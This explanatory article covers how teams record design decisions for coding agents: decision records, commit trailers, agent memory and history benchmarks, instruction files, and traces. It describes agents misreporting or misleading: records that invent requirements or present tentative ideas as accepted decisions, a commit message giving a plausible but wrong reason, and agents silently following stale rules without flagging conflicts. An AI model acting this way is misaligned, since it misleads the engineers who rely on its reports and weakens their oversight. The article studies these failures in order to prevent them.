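If the team later reverses the decision, it writes a new record with a new number. The old record stays in the folder, but the team changes its status to "superseded" and adds a reference to the replacement. For example, if record 14 set the cap at 100 and the shop raised it in record 22 after installing the larger database, record 14 would refer to record 22, and a reader could see both caps and how long each applied.

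Nygard's template has no separate place for rejected options. In *Architecture Decision Record*, Fowler (2026) recommends listing every serious alternative with its pros and cons. He also suggests recording how confident the team is and which changes should make it reconsider. For the rate limit, these additions would cover the cap of 300 and the larger database.

Neither template has a field for who accepted the decision. This omission matters less when a small team agrees on everything in one room. At the shop, "accepted" could mean that the engineer agreed to 100 or only that a reviewer agent approved the pull request, so the record should include a name.

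### Why people leave the reasons out

Software designers rarely benefit from writing down their reasons, because they already know them. MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale* describes a common complaint that designers do this work for the benefit of whoever comes later. Yet designers often enjoy explaining the interesting parts of a design to one another.

*A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2008) asked 81 experienced designers and architects which kinds of reason they used and which they wrote down. The table shows the share who often or always used each kind and the share who often or always wrote it down.

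| Kind of reason | Used it | Documented it |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on the design | 88% | 83% |
| Benefits of the design | 85% | 69% |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | 64% | 49% |
| Certainty that the design would work | 85% | 47% |
| Weaknesses of the design | 56% | 36% |

The respondents were much better at documenting constraints than doubts. Only 43% often or always documented the designs they discarded. When asked why they left reasons out, 60.5% cited a lack of time or budget, 42% a lack of standards and 29.6% a lack of suitable tools. Fewer than 10% thought documenting reasons was useless. These answers are self-reported, and people who valued documentation may have been more likely to respond.

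More time would not solve every problem with decision records. Horner and Atwood argue in *Design Rationale* that designers can't examine every possible issue, so even a careful record is incomplete, and later readers may have trouble finding or using it. Another review, *Design rationale* (2008), concluded that after more than 30 years of research it was still uncertain whether the benefits of recording rationale justified the cost. Many of the proposed systems had received little or no testing.

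*Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006) describes a controlled experiment in which 50 master's students worked on a simulated hospital software project whose requirements had changed and whose designers had left. Each student had to reconsider two earlier decisions, one with the reasons for it and the other with only the outcome. Students made more correct decisions when they had the reasons, both alone and in teams of five, but they weren't significantly faster.

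The records in the experiment were more detailed than Nygard's. They scored the importance of each goal and how well each alternative met it, which allowed readers to compare the alternatives:

benefit of an alternative = sum over all goals of (importance of the goal × how well the alternative meets it)

Keeping the two scores separate makes a record easier to update. In the orders case, a larger database would change how well a cap of 300 protects the service. If the largest client threatened to leave, the importance of serving that client would change instead.

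The experiment shows that reasons can help students on a simulated project, but it didn't test Nygard's shorter format. Falessi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found gains in correctness and speed, though only some were statistically significant.

### What changes when agents write and read the records

An agent can draft a record in seconds, often while the reasons for the decision are still in its context window. This removes much of the effort that Tang's respondents complained about. Stetsenko expects the remaining work to be review rather than writing.

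van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, report a discussion among 22 software practitioners and researchers. Several participants described drafting decision records as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI. They also valued the records as a memory that agents can consult in later sessions. But the group broadly agreed that people should make the architectural decisions and remain accountable for them.

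A person who only approves the agent's text misses some of the benefit of writing it. Fowler thinks writing may be even more valuable than the record itself, because it clarifies the writers' thinking and brings out disagreements. An engineer who had to write "We will limit each client to 100 requests a minute" might have asked about the largest client.

Agents also read records differently from people. In *Coding Agents Love Decision Records*, Davidson (2026) argues that records suit agents because agents begin with little memory of earlier work and see only part of the code. A record gives them the intent behind the code directly, so they are less likely to mistake an incidental detail for a basic rule. Even an agent with lasting memory may not know whether what it remembers is accurate, current or accepted by the team.

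In Davidson's experience, agents can follow a record more rigidly than a person would. In one project, an accepted record still required an outdated way of organising storage. The agent building a new feature added another layer of code to make the feature comply with the old rule, without pointing out the conflict.

Davidson's first remedy was to give agents explicit permission to question old decisions. They then began to record too much. Each clarification became an amendment with its own justification, and small details turned into rules. Davidson now gives agents these instructions:

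- Treat accepted records as binding, proposed records as background and superseded records as history.
- If a task conflicts with an accepted record, stop and discuss which of them should change.
- Propose a record when a change introduces or revises a lasting decision.
- State each rule once, and keep only the current text in the file.

The last instruction departs from Fowler's advice never to edit an accepted record. Davidson lets agents edit the file. Git keeps the earlier versions, and an "Updated" date shows that they exist. An agent then has less old text to read, but a person who wants to know why the cap used to be 100 has to search the file's history. Davidson accepts that other teams will prefer to supersede records. Either method can work if agents know which text is current.

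These observations come from one developer's projects. They are good reasons to include a status field and a rule about conflicts, but they don't show whether agents produce better software with such records.

### Lore's use of commit trailers

Architecture decision records mostly cover large choices, such as which database to use. Smaller choices, such as how a function should handle errors, are far more common and are usually recorded in a commit message, if at all. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 44% of commit messages omitted either what had changed or why.

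Lore, Stetsenko's proposal, puts the reasons for these smaller choices in commit trailers. The first line of the message gives the purpose of the change, and the trailers supply the details:

| Trailer | Content |
|---|---|
| `Constraint` | A condition that shaped the choice and may still apply |
| `Rejected` | An alternative, and the reason against it |
| `Confidence` | Low, medium or high |
| `Scope-risk` | How much of the system the change could affect |
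| `Reversibility` | Whether someone can undo the change cleanly |
| `Directive` | An instruction for whoever changes the code next |
| `Tested` and `Not-tested` | What the author checked and what remains unchecked |
| `Related` | Other relevant commits |

All of the trailers are optional, and teams can add their own. Before changing a file, an agent would run a command to collect the trailers from that file's history.

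Nobody has yet evaluated Lore. Stetsenko proposes a six-month trial in which two teams work on the same project, one with Lore and one with ordinary structured commit messages. The trial would measure agents' success rate, how often they propose rejected approaches again, and how many rounds of review each change needs. But with only one team in each condition, it would be hard to separate Lore's effect from differences between the teams.

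Stetsenko also describes commits as a permanent record that can't drift away from the code. That is true of a single commit, but developers can replace commits. Simon Willison, a software developer, calls Git history "a deliberately authored story" and notes that coding agents are very good at rewriting it. A squash merge can also drop both Lore's and Entire's trailers.

### The rate-limit record in both forms

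Suppose the shop had required a decision record and the engineer had agreed to the cap before merging the change. As a file, the record might read:

```markdown
# 14. Limit each client to 100 requests a minute

Date: 2026-06-03
Status: Accepted by the engineer who owns the orders service
Proposed by: Worker A

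## Context
A faulty script at one client flooded the orders service.
A cap of 300 requests a minute would suit the largest client,
but the orders database timed out in a load test at 300.
The load test at 100 passed. We plan to install a larger database.

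## Decision
We will limit each client to 100 requests a minute.

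## Alternatives rejected
300 requests a minute, because the database timed out.

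## Consequences
A single client can no longer flood the service.
The largest client may need more than we allow.
We have not tested caps between 100 and 300.
Confidence: high that 300 is too many, low that 100 is the
highest safe cap.
Reconsider when: the larger database is running.
```

As a commit message with Lore's trailers, it might read:

```text
Stop one client from flooding the orders service

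A faulty script at one client sent too many requests.
The largest client would prefer a cap of 300 a minute.

Constraint: Orders database timed out at 300 requests a minute
Rejected: Cap of 300 | database timed out in load test
Confidence: medium
Scope-risk: moderate
Reversibility: clean
Directive: Repeat the load test once the larger database is running
Tested: Load test at 100 requests a minute
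Not-tested: Caps between 100 and 300
Accepted-by: The engineer who owns the orders service
```

Lore has no trailer for authority, so `Accepted-by` is an addition. It also has no trailer for the chosen option, here the number 100, because the diff already contains it.

The line about untested caps could be the most useful to the new engineer. Worker A had shown that 300 was too high but hadn't shown that 100 was the highest safe cap, so 200 might have been safe too.

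Both forms are part of Git, so they would survive a move to another host. They differ in how readers find them and how they go out of date:

| | File | Commit trailers |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A folder such as `docs/decisions` | The message of the commit that added the limiter |
| Route from the number 100 | Search the folder, or follow a link in the code | Run `git blame` on the line to find the commit |
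| Route without knowing the code | Read the list of titles | Search all commit messages |
| If someone changes the cap but not the record | The file still gives 100 | `git blame` leads to the new commit, which may give no reason |
| If the database changes but the cap doesn't | The team can update or supersede the file | The old message stays as it was, and the team has to add a correction elsewhere |

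Approval is also easier to record in a file. Worker A would create the file with the status "proposed", and the engineer could change the status to "accepted" in the same pull request. Worker A would write its commit message before the engineer had agreed. The engineer could add `Accepted-by` to the message while squash-merging, but not easily afterwards.

The shop could reasonably use both, with the full record in the file and its number in a commit trailer. A reader could then use `git blame` to get from the line of code to the file. Copying all the details into both places would be a mistake, since the two versions could end up different.

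### Records that agents draft from logs and meetings

If the shop had no record, an agent could try to write one afterwards from worker A's transcript. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with this approach at Idaho National Laboratory. The researchers used coding agents to add two test cases to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials. The project follows a strict nuclear industry quality standard, so they required a readable log of the agents' work as well as the full session files.

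The study found that AI-generated summaries of the logs shortened or obscured the agents' actual decisions "in notable ways". In one test case, the agent first proposed modelling a metal and its thin oxide layer as two separate regions, but this made the model needlessly complicated and was dropped in favour of a single continuous region. A summary of only the finished model would omit the rejected approach. The study doesn't report how many decisions the summaries lost.

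Bhave and colleagues suggest adding instructions to `AGENTS.md`, the project's file of rules for agents, to preserve critical decision points and key prompts. They don't report testing this, and they found that agents in long sessions sometimes neglected instructions in that file. For requirements that agents must not skip, they recommend a Git hook that automatically adds the full session log to the commit. The hook can't guarantee that the summary mentions the right decisions, so the team needs to keep the log long enough to check the summary against it.

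Meetings are a harder source because people wander off the subject and often leave decisions unfinished. In *GADR*, da Silva and Gama (2026) built a system that turns meeting transcripts into records in Nygard's format. One step extracts possible decisions, and another looks for overlaps, omissions and irrelevant material. The system then adds background from the web and other projects' records before drafting the record.

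The system drafted decision records from the transcripts of five meetings. Fifteen participants reviewed the drafts from their own projects and found the record clear and complete in 51 of 55 evaluations. Separately, four senior architects listed 23 decisions from the transcripts, and the system's 17 records covered about 18 of them.

Yet some clear records contained details that nobody had mentioned. A record for an online game included a requirement for 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users, which the system had copied from an unrelated project's record. The system also presented some tentative ideas as accepted decisions, such as a Python script that participants in one meeting had discussed only as a possibility.

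Such errors could do more damage once agents read the records. If agents treat accepted records as binding, as Davidson instructs, a later agent might design the game for 5,000 users nobody had asked it to support. Da Silva and Gama therefore recommend treating generated records as drafts. Reviewers should check each detail against the transcript and confirm that the team made the decision. At the shop, every generated record could start as "proposed" and link to the part of the session that supports each number.

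### Which choices deserve a record

Nygard reserved records for choices that affect a system's structure, dependencies, interfaces or construction techniques, or general qualities such as speed. The participants in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion used criticality to decide how closely people should supervise an agent. They defined it as a combination of uncertainty and the cost of changing the decision later. The same test could help a team choose what to record:

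| Choice in the orders case | Where to record it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cap of 100 | A file that the owner confirms | It affects clients and depends on a database that will change |
| The type of error that clients receive | Commit trailers | Clients' programs may come to depend on it |
| The wording of the error message | Nowhere | Anyone can read it in the code and change it cheaply |

Records can also be shorter than a full template. In *The value of design rationale information*, Falessi, Briand and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments with 75 master's students and found that the value of each kind of information depended on the task. Keeping only the items that readers had needed at least half the time cut the documentation by about half. A team could review which parts of its records people and agents use, and drop the rest from the template.

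The person who confirms a record should have authority over the part of the system it affects. For the cap, that is the engineer who owns the orders service, not the agent that proposed the number or another agent that reviewed it.

Confirmation means little if the engineer has to give it too often. Van Heesch and colleagues warn of "fly-by approval", in which people who receive frequent requests from agents agree without thinking, much as they dismiss cookie notices. If the shop's agents proposed 30 records a week and each took five minutes to check, the engineer would spend two and a half hours a week checking records and would probably start skimming.

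When an agent produces dozens of records, the team should first have it combine those that describe the same choice and move minor ones into commit trailers. The owner can then confirm the few where a mistake would cause serious problems. The rest can stay "proposed", so later agents can read them without having to follow them. For the rate limit, the engineer would only have to decide before the merge whether 100 requests a minute is acceptable until the larger database arrives.

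## Does recorded history help the agents that come later?

Suppose the shop kept worker A's transcript and the decision record, and an agent now has to raise the cap for the largest client. The history could keep the agent from trying 300 on a database that can't handle it. It could also lead the agent to stick to 100 after the larger database has arrived. In 2026, several research groups tested effects like these by giving agents the same tasks with and without some kind of history.

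### Earlier tasks from the same project

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It matches 555 programming tasks from 22 repositories with 4,869 earlier pull requests from the same repositories, each turned into a task that an agent could attempt. Every earlier pull request had closed before the later task's pull request was opened, and reviewers removed any that gave away the answer. Annotators labelled each earlier task as strongly related to the later one (for example, a bug with the same cause), weakly related or unrelated.

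The experiments used 344 of the 555 tasks, all from Python projects. Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, redid the earlier tasks in date order, and a memory system saved notes from its sessions for later retrieval. The recorded history therefore came from the agent rather than the original developers. The researchers then froze the notes and had the agent attempt the later task three times.

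The researchers also had to keep the agent from looking up the original fixes online. With no history, it solved 93% of the tasks when it had unrestricted web access and 73% when they blocked online sources of those fixes.

In three trial runs without history, the agent usually failed 133 of the tasks and usually solved the other 211. The researchers used all 133 to test whether history would help the agent solve them, and 50 of the 211 to test whether history would make it do worse. In new runs without history, the agent solved 35.3% of the usually failed tasks and 94.0% of the usually solved ones.

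They compared five memory systems with a simpler method, which put the raw transcripts of the earlier tasks straight into the context window. To measure the effect on a task, they paired each of the three runs with history with each of the three runs without it, which gives nine pairs:

rescue = share of pairs in which only the run with history succeeded

harm = share of pairs in which only the run without history succeeded

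change in the success rate = rescue − harm

For example, if the agent solved a task in one of three runs without history and two of three with it, four of the nine pairs count as rescue and one as harm. The difference is three ninths, which matches the rise in success rate from one third to two thirds. Both measures include luck, because an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so even a memory system with no effect would show some rescue and some harm.

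The table gives the results for the 133 usually failed tasks with the longest history, which contained 13 to 35 earlier tasks.

| History given | Tasks solved | Rescue | Harm | Input tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | – | – | About 6 million | 185 |
| Raw transcripts | 39.6% | 11.8% | 7.5% | 32.9 million | 113 |
| A-Mem | 41.6% | 13.2% | 6.9% | 6.5 million | 184 |
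| Mem0 | 41.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% | 5.9 million | 166 |
| MemOS | 35.3% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 6.7 million | 189 |
| Supermemory | 39.3% | 11.2% | 7.2% | 6.2 million | 183 |
| Claude-Mem | 42.6% | 12.1% | 4.8% | 6.2 million | 181 |

Four of the five memory systems raised the success rate by 4 to 7 percentage points, and the fifth, MemOS, made no difference. The tasks that agents usually solved left little room for improvement. With the longest history, the five systems averaged 93.3% on these tasks, slightly below the 94.0% without history, and raw transcripts lowered the rate to 90.0%.

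Weighting the two groups by size gives a rough estimate that the agent would solve 71.3% of all 344 tasks without history.

| History given | Average of five memory systems | Raw transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Related tasks only | 73.6% | 74.8% |
| Related and unrelated tasks | 72.4% | 71.3% |
| Longest history | 72.7% | 70.5% |

These differences are small, and some could be due to chance. The estimate also uses only 50 of the 211 usually solved tasks. Still, raw transcripts gave the best result when every earlier task was related and the worst when the history was longest. An agent changing the shop's limiter should probably receive worker A's transcript, but not the transcripts of the last 35 jobs.

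More elaborate systems didn't clearly do better than simple ones. Chen and colleagues also tried 29 other memory systems once each on 150 tasks, using only related history. The systems solved between 46.0% and 52.7% of the tasks, and 22 of the 29 beat the 47.8% solved without history. A plain text search over stored notes solved 50.0%.

### What transcripts keep and summaries drop

Raw transcripts affected the agent's effort much more than its success. On tasks the agent usually failed, the longest history cut the number of steps by almost 40%. However, the model rereads its whole context at every step, so each step processed about 290,000 tokens, roughly ten times as many as without history. Having an agent read transcripts this way is therefore expensive, even though storing them is cheap.

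Most of the steps saved came between the agent's first and last edits. The agent also searched and opened files less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that a raw transcript shows, in order, which files an earlier agent inspected, what it tried and what the tests returned, while an agent given a summary has to work some of this out again.

Mem0 instructs the model that writes its memories to leave out proposals that nobody accepted and test results that stand alone. In the orders case, the cap of 300 is a rejected proposal and the load test is a test result, so Mem0 could store "the cap is 100 requests a minute" and drop everything that explains it. Claude-Mem makes notes after each tool call and also summarises what the agent investigated and learned, so it would be more likely to keep the load test. It also had the best results in the table, but the systems differ in too many ways to attribute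 this to the format of its notes.

On tasks that were usually solved, giving the agent raw transcripts from the longest history cut the average from about 131 steps to 81, but the agent also failed more often. Some of the steps it skipped may have been checks it needed.

History rarely helped the agent find the right files. On 68 tasks that it had failed in all three fresh runs without history, it had already edited 74% of the files that the developers changed, and history almost never increased that share. Its edits did improve with history, and the share of broken tests that it repaired rose from 18.1% to between 23% and 29%. Part of that rise is probably luck, because an agent that fails a task three times may succeed on the next attempt.

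### Why history made some attempts fail

To separate harm from luck, Chen and colleagues read failed transcripts from 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three fresh runs without history. They found 115 failures in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision, out of about 3,400 attempts. The agents tended to treat an old solution as the answer and did not check whether it suited the new task. The researchers describe four patterns, which might look like this at the shop:

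- Incompatible assumptions: an agent keeps the cap at 100 because of the old database, although the shop has replaced it.
- Wrong place: an agent told to limit password attempts copies the orders limiter into a part of the program that never sees the passwords.
- Too broad a change: an agent asked to raise one client's cap rewrites the limits for every client.
- Failure to revise: an agent continues with the old approach after a test shows that it doesn't work.

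The most common error was using a solution in the wrong place, often after the agent had found the correct file. Incompatible assumptions were most common when the history contained only related tasks. Better search would not prevent them, because a relevant old task can still have an outdated solution.

Chen and colleagues recommend recording when each memory applies. The shop's decision record does this with the line "Reconsider when: the larger database is running", and an agent could check that condition before relying on the cap. But Chen and colleagues didn't test memories with such conditions, so it isn't known how many of the 115 failures the conditions would have prevented.

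### Reasons that tell an agent how much to change

The code often doesn't show how far a change should go. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with logging code, the lines that make a program write messages about what it is doing. Developers remove such lines when they expose private data, slow the program down or fill the log with noise.

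The researchers collected 387 real cases in which developers had removed logging code. They gave agents the source file and a description of the goal, without naming the lines to remove. An attempt counted as a match only if the agent removed exactly the same logging code as the developers and left unrelated code alone. The researchers then repeated the test with two of the agents, this time including the commit message and any discussion among the developers.

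| Information given | Claude Code | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Task and source file | 11.1% | 19.6% |
| With general guidance on removing logging code | 12.7% | 20.9% |
| With the commit message and discussion | 22.2% | 28.2% |
| With both | 21.4% | 26.4% |

The developers' own words helped much more than general advice. In one case, a program warned users when it couldn't find a security library. The developers had explained in a discussion that the library's absence was normal on some systems, so the warning was misleading. Without seeing that discussion, Claude Code kept the warning and removed other messages instead.

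This result is limited evidence about old records, because the commit message and discussion seem to come from the change the agent was trying to reproduce, so they explained its current task rather than an earlier one. It does show that agents can use a written reason to decide what to change. A later agent at the shop would also have to judge whether worker A's reason still applied. Even with the discussion, more than 70% of the agents' changes differed from the developers', though some of those may also have been acceptable.

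### Commit history as a guide to repairs

The logging study used explanations written by people. In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could use a history written by another agent. They collected 453 large patches in which an agent had broken tests that previously passed. A program called RucTangle, which uses a separate agent, divided each patch into small commits with messages and checked that the code could still run after each one. It then used `git bisect`, which searches the versions between a good one and a bad one, to find the commit that probably caused the failure. A repair agent then tried to fix the code.

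A repair counted as successful only if it fixed every broken test and broke no others. The researchers tested the first two models in the table on all 453 patches and the other four on a sample of 150.

| Model repairing the code | Without history | With history and bisect result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% |
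| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% |

The three models with the lowest success rates gained between 4 and 7 points, while the other three gained at most about 3. Stronger models may benefit less from this kind of history, but six models are too few to establish that.

The bisect result may also explain much of the benefit, since finding the faulty commit might help even if its message were empty. Jiang and colleagues tried two other programs that divided the patches into commits but didn't supply a bisect result. These raised success by only 0.5 to 1.9 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next and Nemotron. They also produced different commits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bisect result.

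With the history, all six models fixed the original failures more often, but five also broke other tests more often. GPT-6-Luna fixed all the original failures in 79.3% of attempts, up from 70.7%, but introduced new failures in 43.3%, up from 34.0%. Its overall success rate therefore fell slightly.

A stated reason can change how a later agent repairs code. In one project, an agent had added a line that marked part of a file as processed but also erased its contents too early. In one repair attempt without the history, a model deleted the line, which fixed the original test but broke three others. With the history, the same model read in the commit message why the line existed and moved it to a later point. That repair passed every test.

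In another project, an agent had mistakenly deleted some line breaks from a help page. RucTangle identified the correct commit, but according to the commit message, the line breaks were "redundant" and other code already handled them. One repair agent found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it. Each time, it reread the message and doubted itself, until it ran out of steps without changing anything.

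The agent that wrote this message had not made the change. It saw the patch afterwards and supplied a plausible reason. A record drafted months later from worker A's code could also contain a plausible but wrong reason, such as that the largest client had asked for a cap of 100.

### Instruction files, and the example set by existing code

Many projects already keep an instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which agents receive at the start of every session. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested these files on real tasks from three Python projects, 15 for Claude Code and 17 for Codex. The agents worked without the file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a set of pages they could open when needed.

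Neither the whole file nor the separate pages clearly changed how many tasks the agents solved. Claude Code solved 53.3% without the file and 55.6% with either version. Codex solved 58.8% without it, 56.9% with the whole file and 52.9% with the separate pages. The experiment was small, and by Khatri's own calculation it would have missed a 30-point difference 43% of the time. It therefore can't rule out a benefit as large as the one Chen and colleagues measured.

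Khatri also examined attempts that had failed by only a few tests, and found that the agents lacked skill more than information. In one attempt, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. A general guide to the project would not have prevented that mistake.

The files did affect how one agent worked. In a project whose file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran it 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file and 1.67 times with the separate pages. Its average time fell by about a quarter. Codex showed no such saving, and the result comes from only five tasks.

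Khatri describes two earlier studies that also disagree. Lulla and colleagues found that instruction files reduced running time and output, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files raised cost by more than 20% with no significant gain in success. These mixed results concern files of mostly general advice, and a specific decision can have a far stronger effect.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four agents six choices, each between two implementations that both passed the tests, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. With no example to follow, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice. When all the existing code used the opposite option, they followed the code in 359 of 360 trials.

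The agents mostly copied the nearest code. When three files for the part of the program they were working on used one option and three files for a similar part used the other, they followed the nearby files in 347 of 360 trials. In one arrangement, a single nearby example in the right file had more influence than two in other files. The agents copied the pattern even though they couldn't know whether an earlier developer had chosen it for a good reason or by accident.

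An agent adding another operation to the orders service would therefore probably copy the cap of 100, even if nobody meant it to apply there. When a decision goes unrecorded, later agents still follow it, but without knowing its limits or its reason.

A written rule changed this. The researchers set all the existing code against the option they wanted and tested two agents on two of the choices:

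| Guidance | Correct and used the requested option |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| An example of the requested option | 38 of 60 |
| A rule saying it takes priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The rule worked equally well in an instruction file. In four open-source projects, adding such a rule to the instruction file raised the number of successful trials from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. Khatri's files may have made little difference because they rarely specified the choice a task depended on, while these rules always did.

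However, the rules contained no reasons. One was to return identifiers as text, with a note that this took precedence over the existing code. The experiment supports recording the choice and its priority, but it doesn't show that agents also need the reason. Reasons should matter most when circumstances change, which Zhu and colleagues didn't test.

### Records that no longer match the code

If agents follow written rules this closely, a wrong rule could do a lot of damage. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code they described, checking 41,090 statements about where files and folders were and 184 rules about which parts of a program could use which others.

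An estimated 2.2% of the locations were wrong. When developers moved or deleted code, they corrected or removed 61% of the statements that had become wrong, usually in the same commit. The rest tended to stay wrong for months. The study followed each statement for a median of only 1.7 months, so it provides little evidence about records that are several years old.

The rules were much less reliable. At least 33 of the 184, or 18%, were untrue on the day someone wrote them, and nearly all of those stayed untrue. Most described what the team wanted, while older code still did something else. One project's file banned a library from its business code, but that code used the library in 107 places.

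An agent in that project would find one rule and 107 counterexamples. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it would follow the rule if the rule came with a statement that it overrides existing code. They didn't test a rule without that statement, so it is unclear what the agent would do here. Ghimire and Damian suggest that the file should include the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For example, the shop might write, "New services use the shared limiter. The orders service still has its own, and we plan to replace it."

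Such a note also needs to give a reason so that later agents can judge when it no longer applies. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the instructions for agents gave no reason.

### Which decisions a program can check

Automatic checks could catch some stale records before an agent relies on them. Ghimire and Damian cite work by Su and colleagues, in which language models were good at spotting code that broke an architecture decision record, provided that the code itself showed the decision. Many parts of a decision don't show up in code, as the shop's record illustrates:

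| Statement in the record | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The cap is 100 requests a minute | Compare it with the number in the code |
| The database timed out at 300 | Repeat the load test, if the old database still exists |
| Reconsider when the larger database is running | Look at the service's current settings |
| The engineer accepted the cap | None in the code; someone has to find the approval |

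Checking even simple rules requires some human review. Ghimire and Damian wrote a program that looks for forbidden import statements, the lines in a file that load other parts of the code. It reported violations of 54 rules, but people could confirm only 32 of them. In some of the other cases, the project had listed an exception elsewhere. The program also missed violations of 5 rules in a sample of 40 for which it had reported none.

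A check can also report the wrong problem. If the engineer raised the cap to 200 and forgot to update the record, a program would report that the code violated the decision, when the record was actually out of date. The program can detect the mismatch, but someone with authority over the service has to say which of the two is current.

### A record written by one agent and read by another

None of these experiments quite reproduces the shop's situation. In Chen and colleagues' study, the same agent and model produced the history and later used it. Jiang and colleagues used different models to write and repair the code, but another agent reconstructed the history after the change. KC and Budathoki's handoff notes helped agents resume unfinished work, not change a finished system months later. The missing test would have one agent record a decision while making it and a different agent, perhaps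 from another company, work on the same project later.

A change of model could affect how useful the notes are. Worker A might write only "300 fails under load" because the test settings were in its context, and another model reading the note might lack details such as how long the test ran or which database it used. A model may also rely more readily on notes in its own style than on another model's. These studies did not measure either effect.

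The usual way of scoring agents would also understate a record's value. Chen and colleagues counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests. An agent asked to raise the cap to 300 could write code that passes every test of the limiter and still overloads the orders database, because no test covers the database under real traffic. A decision record is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, so a benchmark that relies on ordinary tests could show no benefit from having one.

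A better experiment would give later agents the code alone, the code with decision records, or the code with both records and transcripts. Some of the recorded reasons would be out of date by the time the agents read them. The researchers could then count how often agents chose an option that had already been rejected and how often they followed a rule that no longer applied. Stetsenko's proposed trial of Lore would measure only the first.

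In the meantime, the shop could give an agent the decision record for the code it is about to change. The record would list the cap alongside the condition for reconsidering it. If the agent needed details of the load test, it could search worker A's transcript rather than read all of it, which would keep unrelated work out of its context. The agent should check which database is running before it relies on the old result.

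## Can a failure be traced to the agent that caused it?

Suppose the largest client sends more than 100 requests a minute and the orders service starts refusing its orders. Worker A chose the 100-request limit, but the engineer's ticket left the number open and the reviewer agent approved the change. To find out which agent caused the failure, the shop needs a record of what each agent received and did, and someone has to judge which of those actions contributed to the failure.

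### What a trace contains

Observability means recording enough about a running system to explain its behaviour later. For a job with many parts, this record is usually a trace, which times and links the operations in a run. Each operation is called a span and has a name, a start and end time, a status, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it.

A small trace of the rate-limit work might look like this:

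| Span | Operation | Parent | Start | End | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `invoke_agent orchestrator` | None | 10:00 | 10:31 | OK |
| 2 | `invoke_agent worker-a` | 1 | 10:02 | 10:24 | OK |
| 3 | `execute_tool load_test` | 2 | 10:08 | 10:11 | Error: timeout |
| 4 | `execute_tool load_test` | 2 | 10:15 | 10:20 | OK |
| 5 | `invoke_agent worker-b` | 1 | 10:02 | 10:13 | OK |
| 6 | `invoke_agent worker-c` | 1 | 10:03 | 10:16 | OK |
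| 7 | `invoke_agent reviewer` | 1 | 10:26 | 10:30 | OK |

The parent identifiers show a fork, where the orchestrator started all three workers. The times show that the workers ran in parallel and that the review came afterwards. A span has only one parent, so the table doesn't show the join, where the orchestrator combined A's and B's work and dropped C's. A developer can add links between spans to record this.

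Timestamps can also be misleading. Clocks on different machines may show different times, and even with perfect clocks, one event can follow another without depending on it. Jarmak warns that a list sorted by completion time can make the worker that finished last look responsible for a conflict it didn't cause. Version numbers for the files each worker read are better evidence of what information it had.

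The operation names in the table come from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines shared names for starting an agent, running a tool and identifying a conversation, so that one company's software can read another's traces. These conventions are still marked "Development", and their names may change. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August.

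Programs that follow the conventions should record an agent's name and the conversation's identifier when they are available. The chat history and the system instructions are "Opt-In", so a program leaves them out unless someone turns them on. This is a reasonable default for monitoring because prompts can be long and contain personal data. But under this default, the shop's trace would contain a load test that timed out without the instructions that led to it. The trace would include the number 300 only if the shop also recorded what worker A passed to the tool.

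### What a trace leaves out

Engineers mostly use traces to monitor live services, where they care about the last few hours or days. To save money, many teams keep only a sample of their traces. If the shop kept one in ten at random, it would have a 10% chance of still having the trace of the rate-limit run. Some teams instead keep only traces of runs whose final status is failure. The rate-limit run ended successfully, so that rule would discard its trace, even though the run's result caused trouble six months later.

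Even a complete trace would record little about authority. It shows that the reviewer ran for four minutes, but not what the reviewer had to check or whether it was allowed to accept the cap on the shop's behalf. It also omits the engineer's merge, which happened after the trace ended.

A decision record has the opposite weakness. It can show which person accepted 100 and why, but not that the load test took place. A link from the record to the load test's span would let a reader check.

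### Observations and interpretations

Jarmak recommends that each run have an identifier, the task, the model and configuration versions, a reference to the starting state and an ordered list of steps. Each step should then have its own fields. For worker A's first load test, they might contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | Worker A, in this particular session |
| Inputs | The ticket, and the version of the limiter under test |
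| Intended action | Find out whether a cap of 300 is safe |
| Tool request | Run the load test at 300 requests a minute |
| Tool response | Exit code 1, with a database timeout in the output |
| Resulting state | No change to the code |
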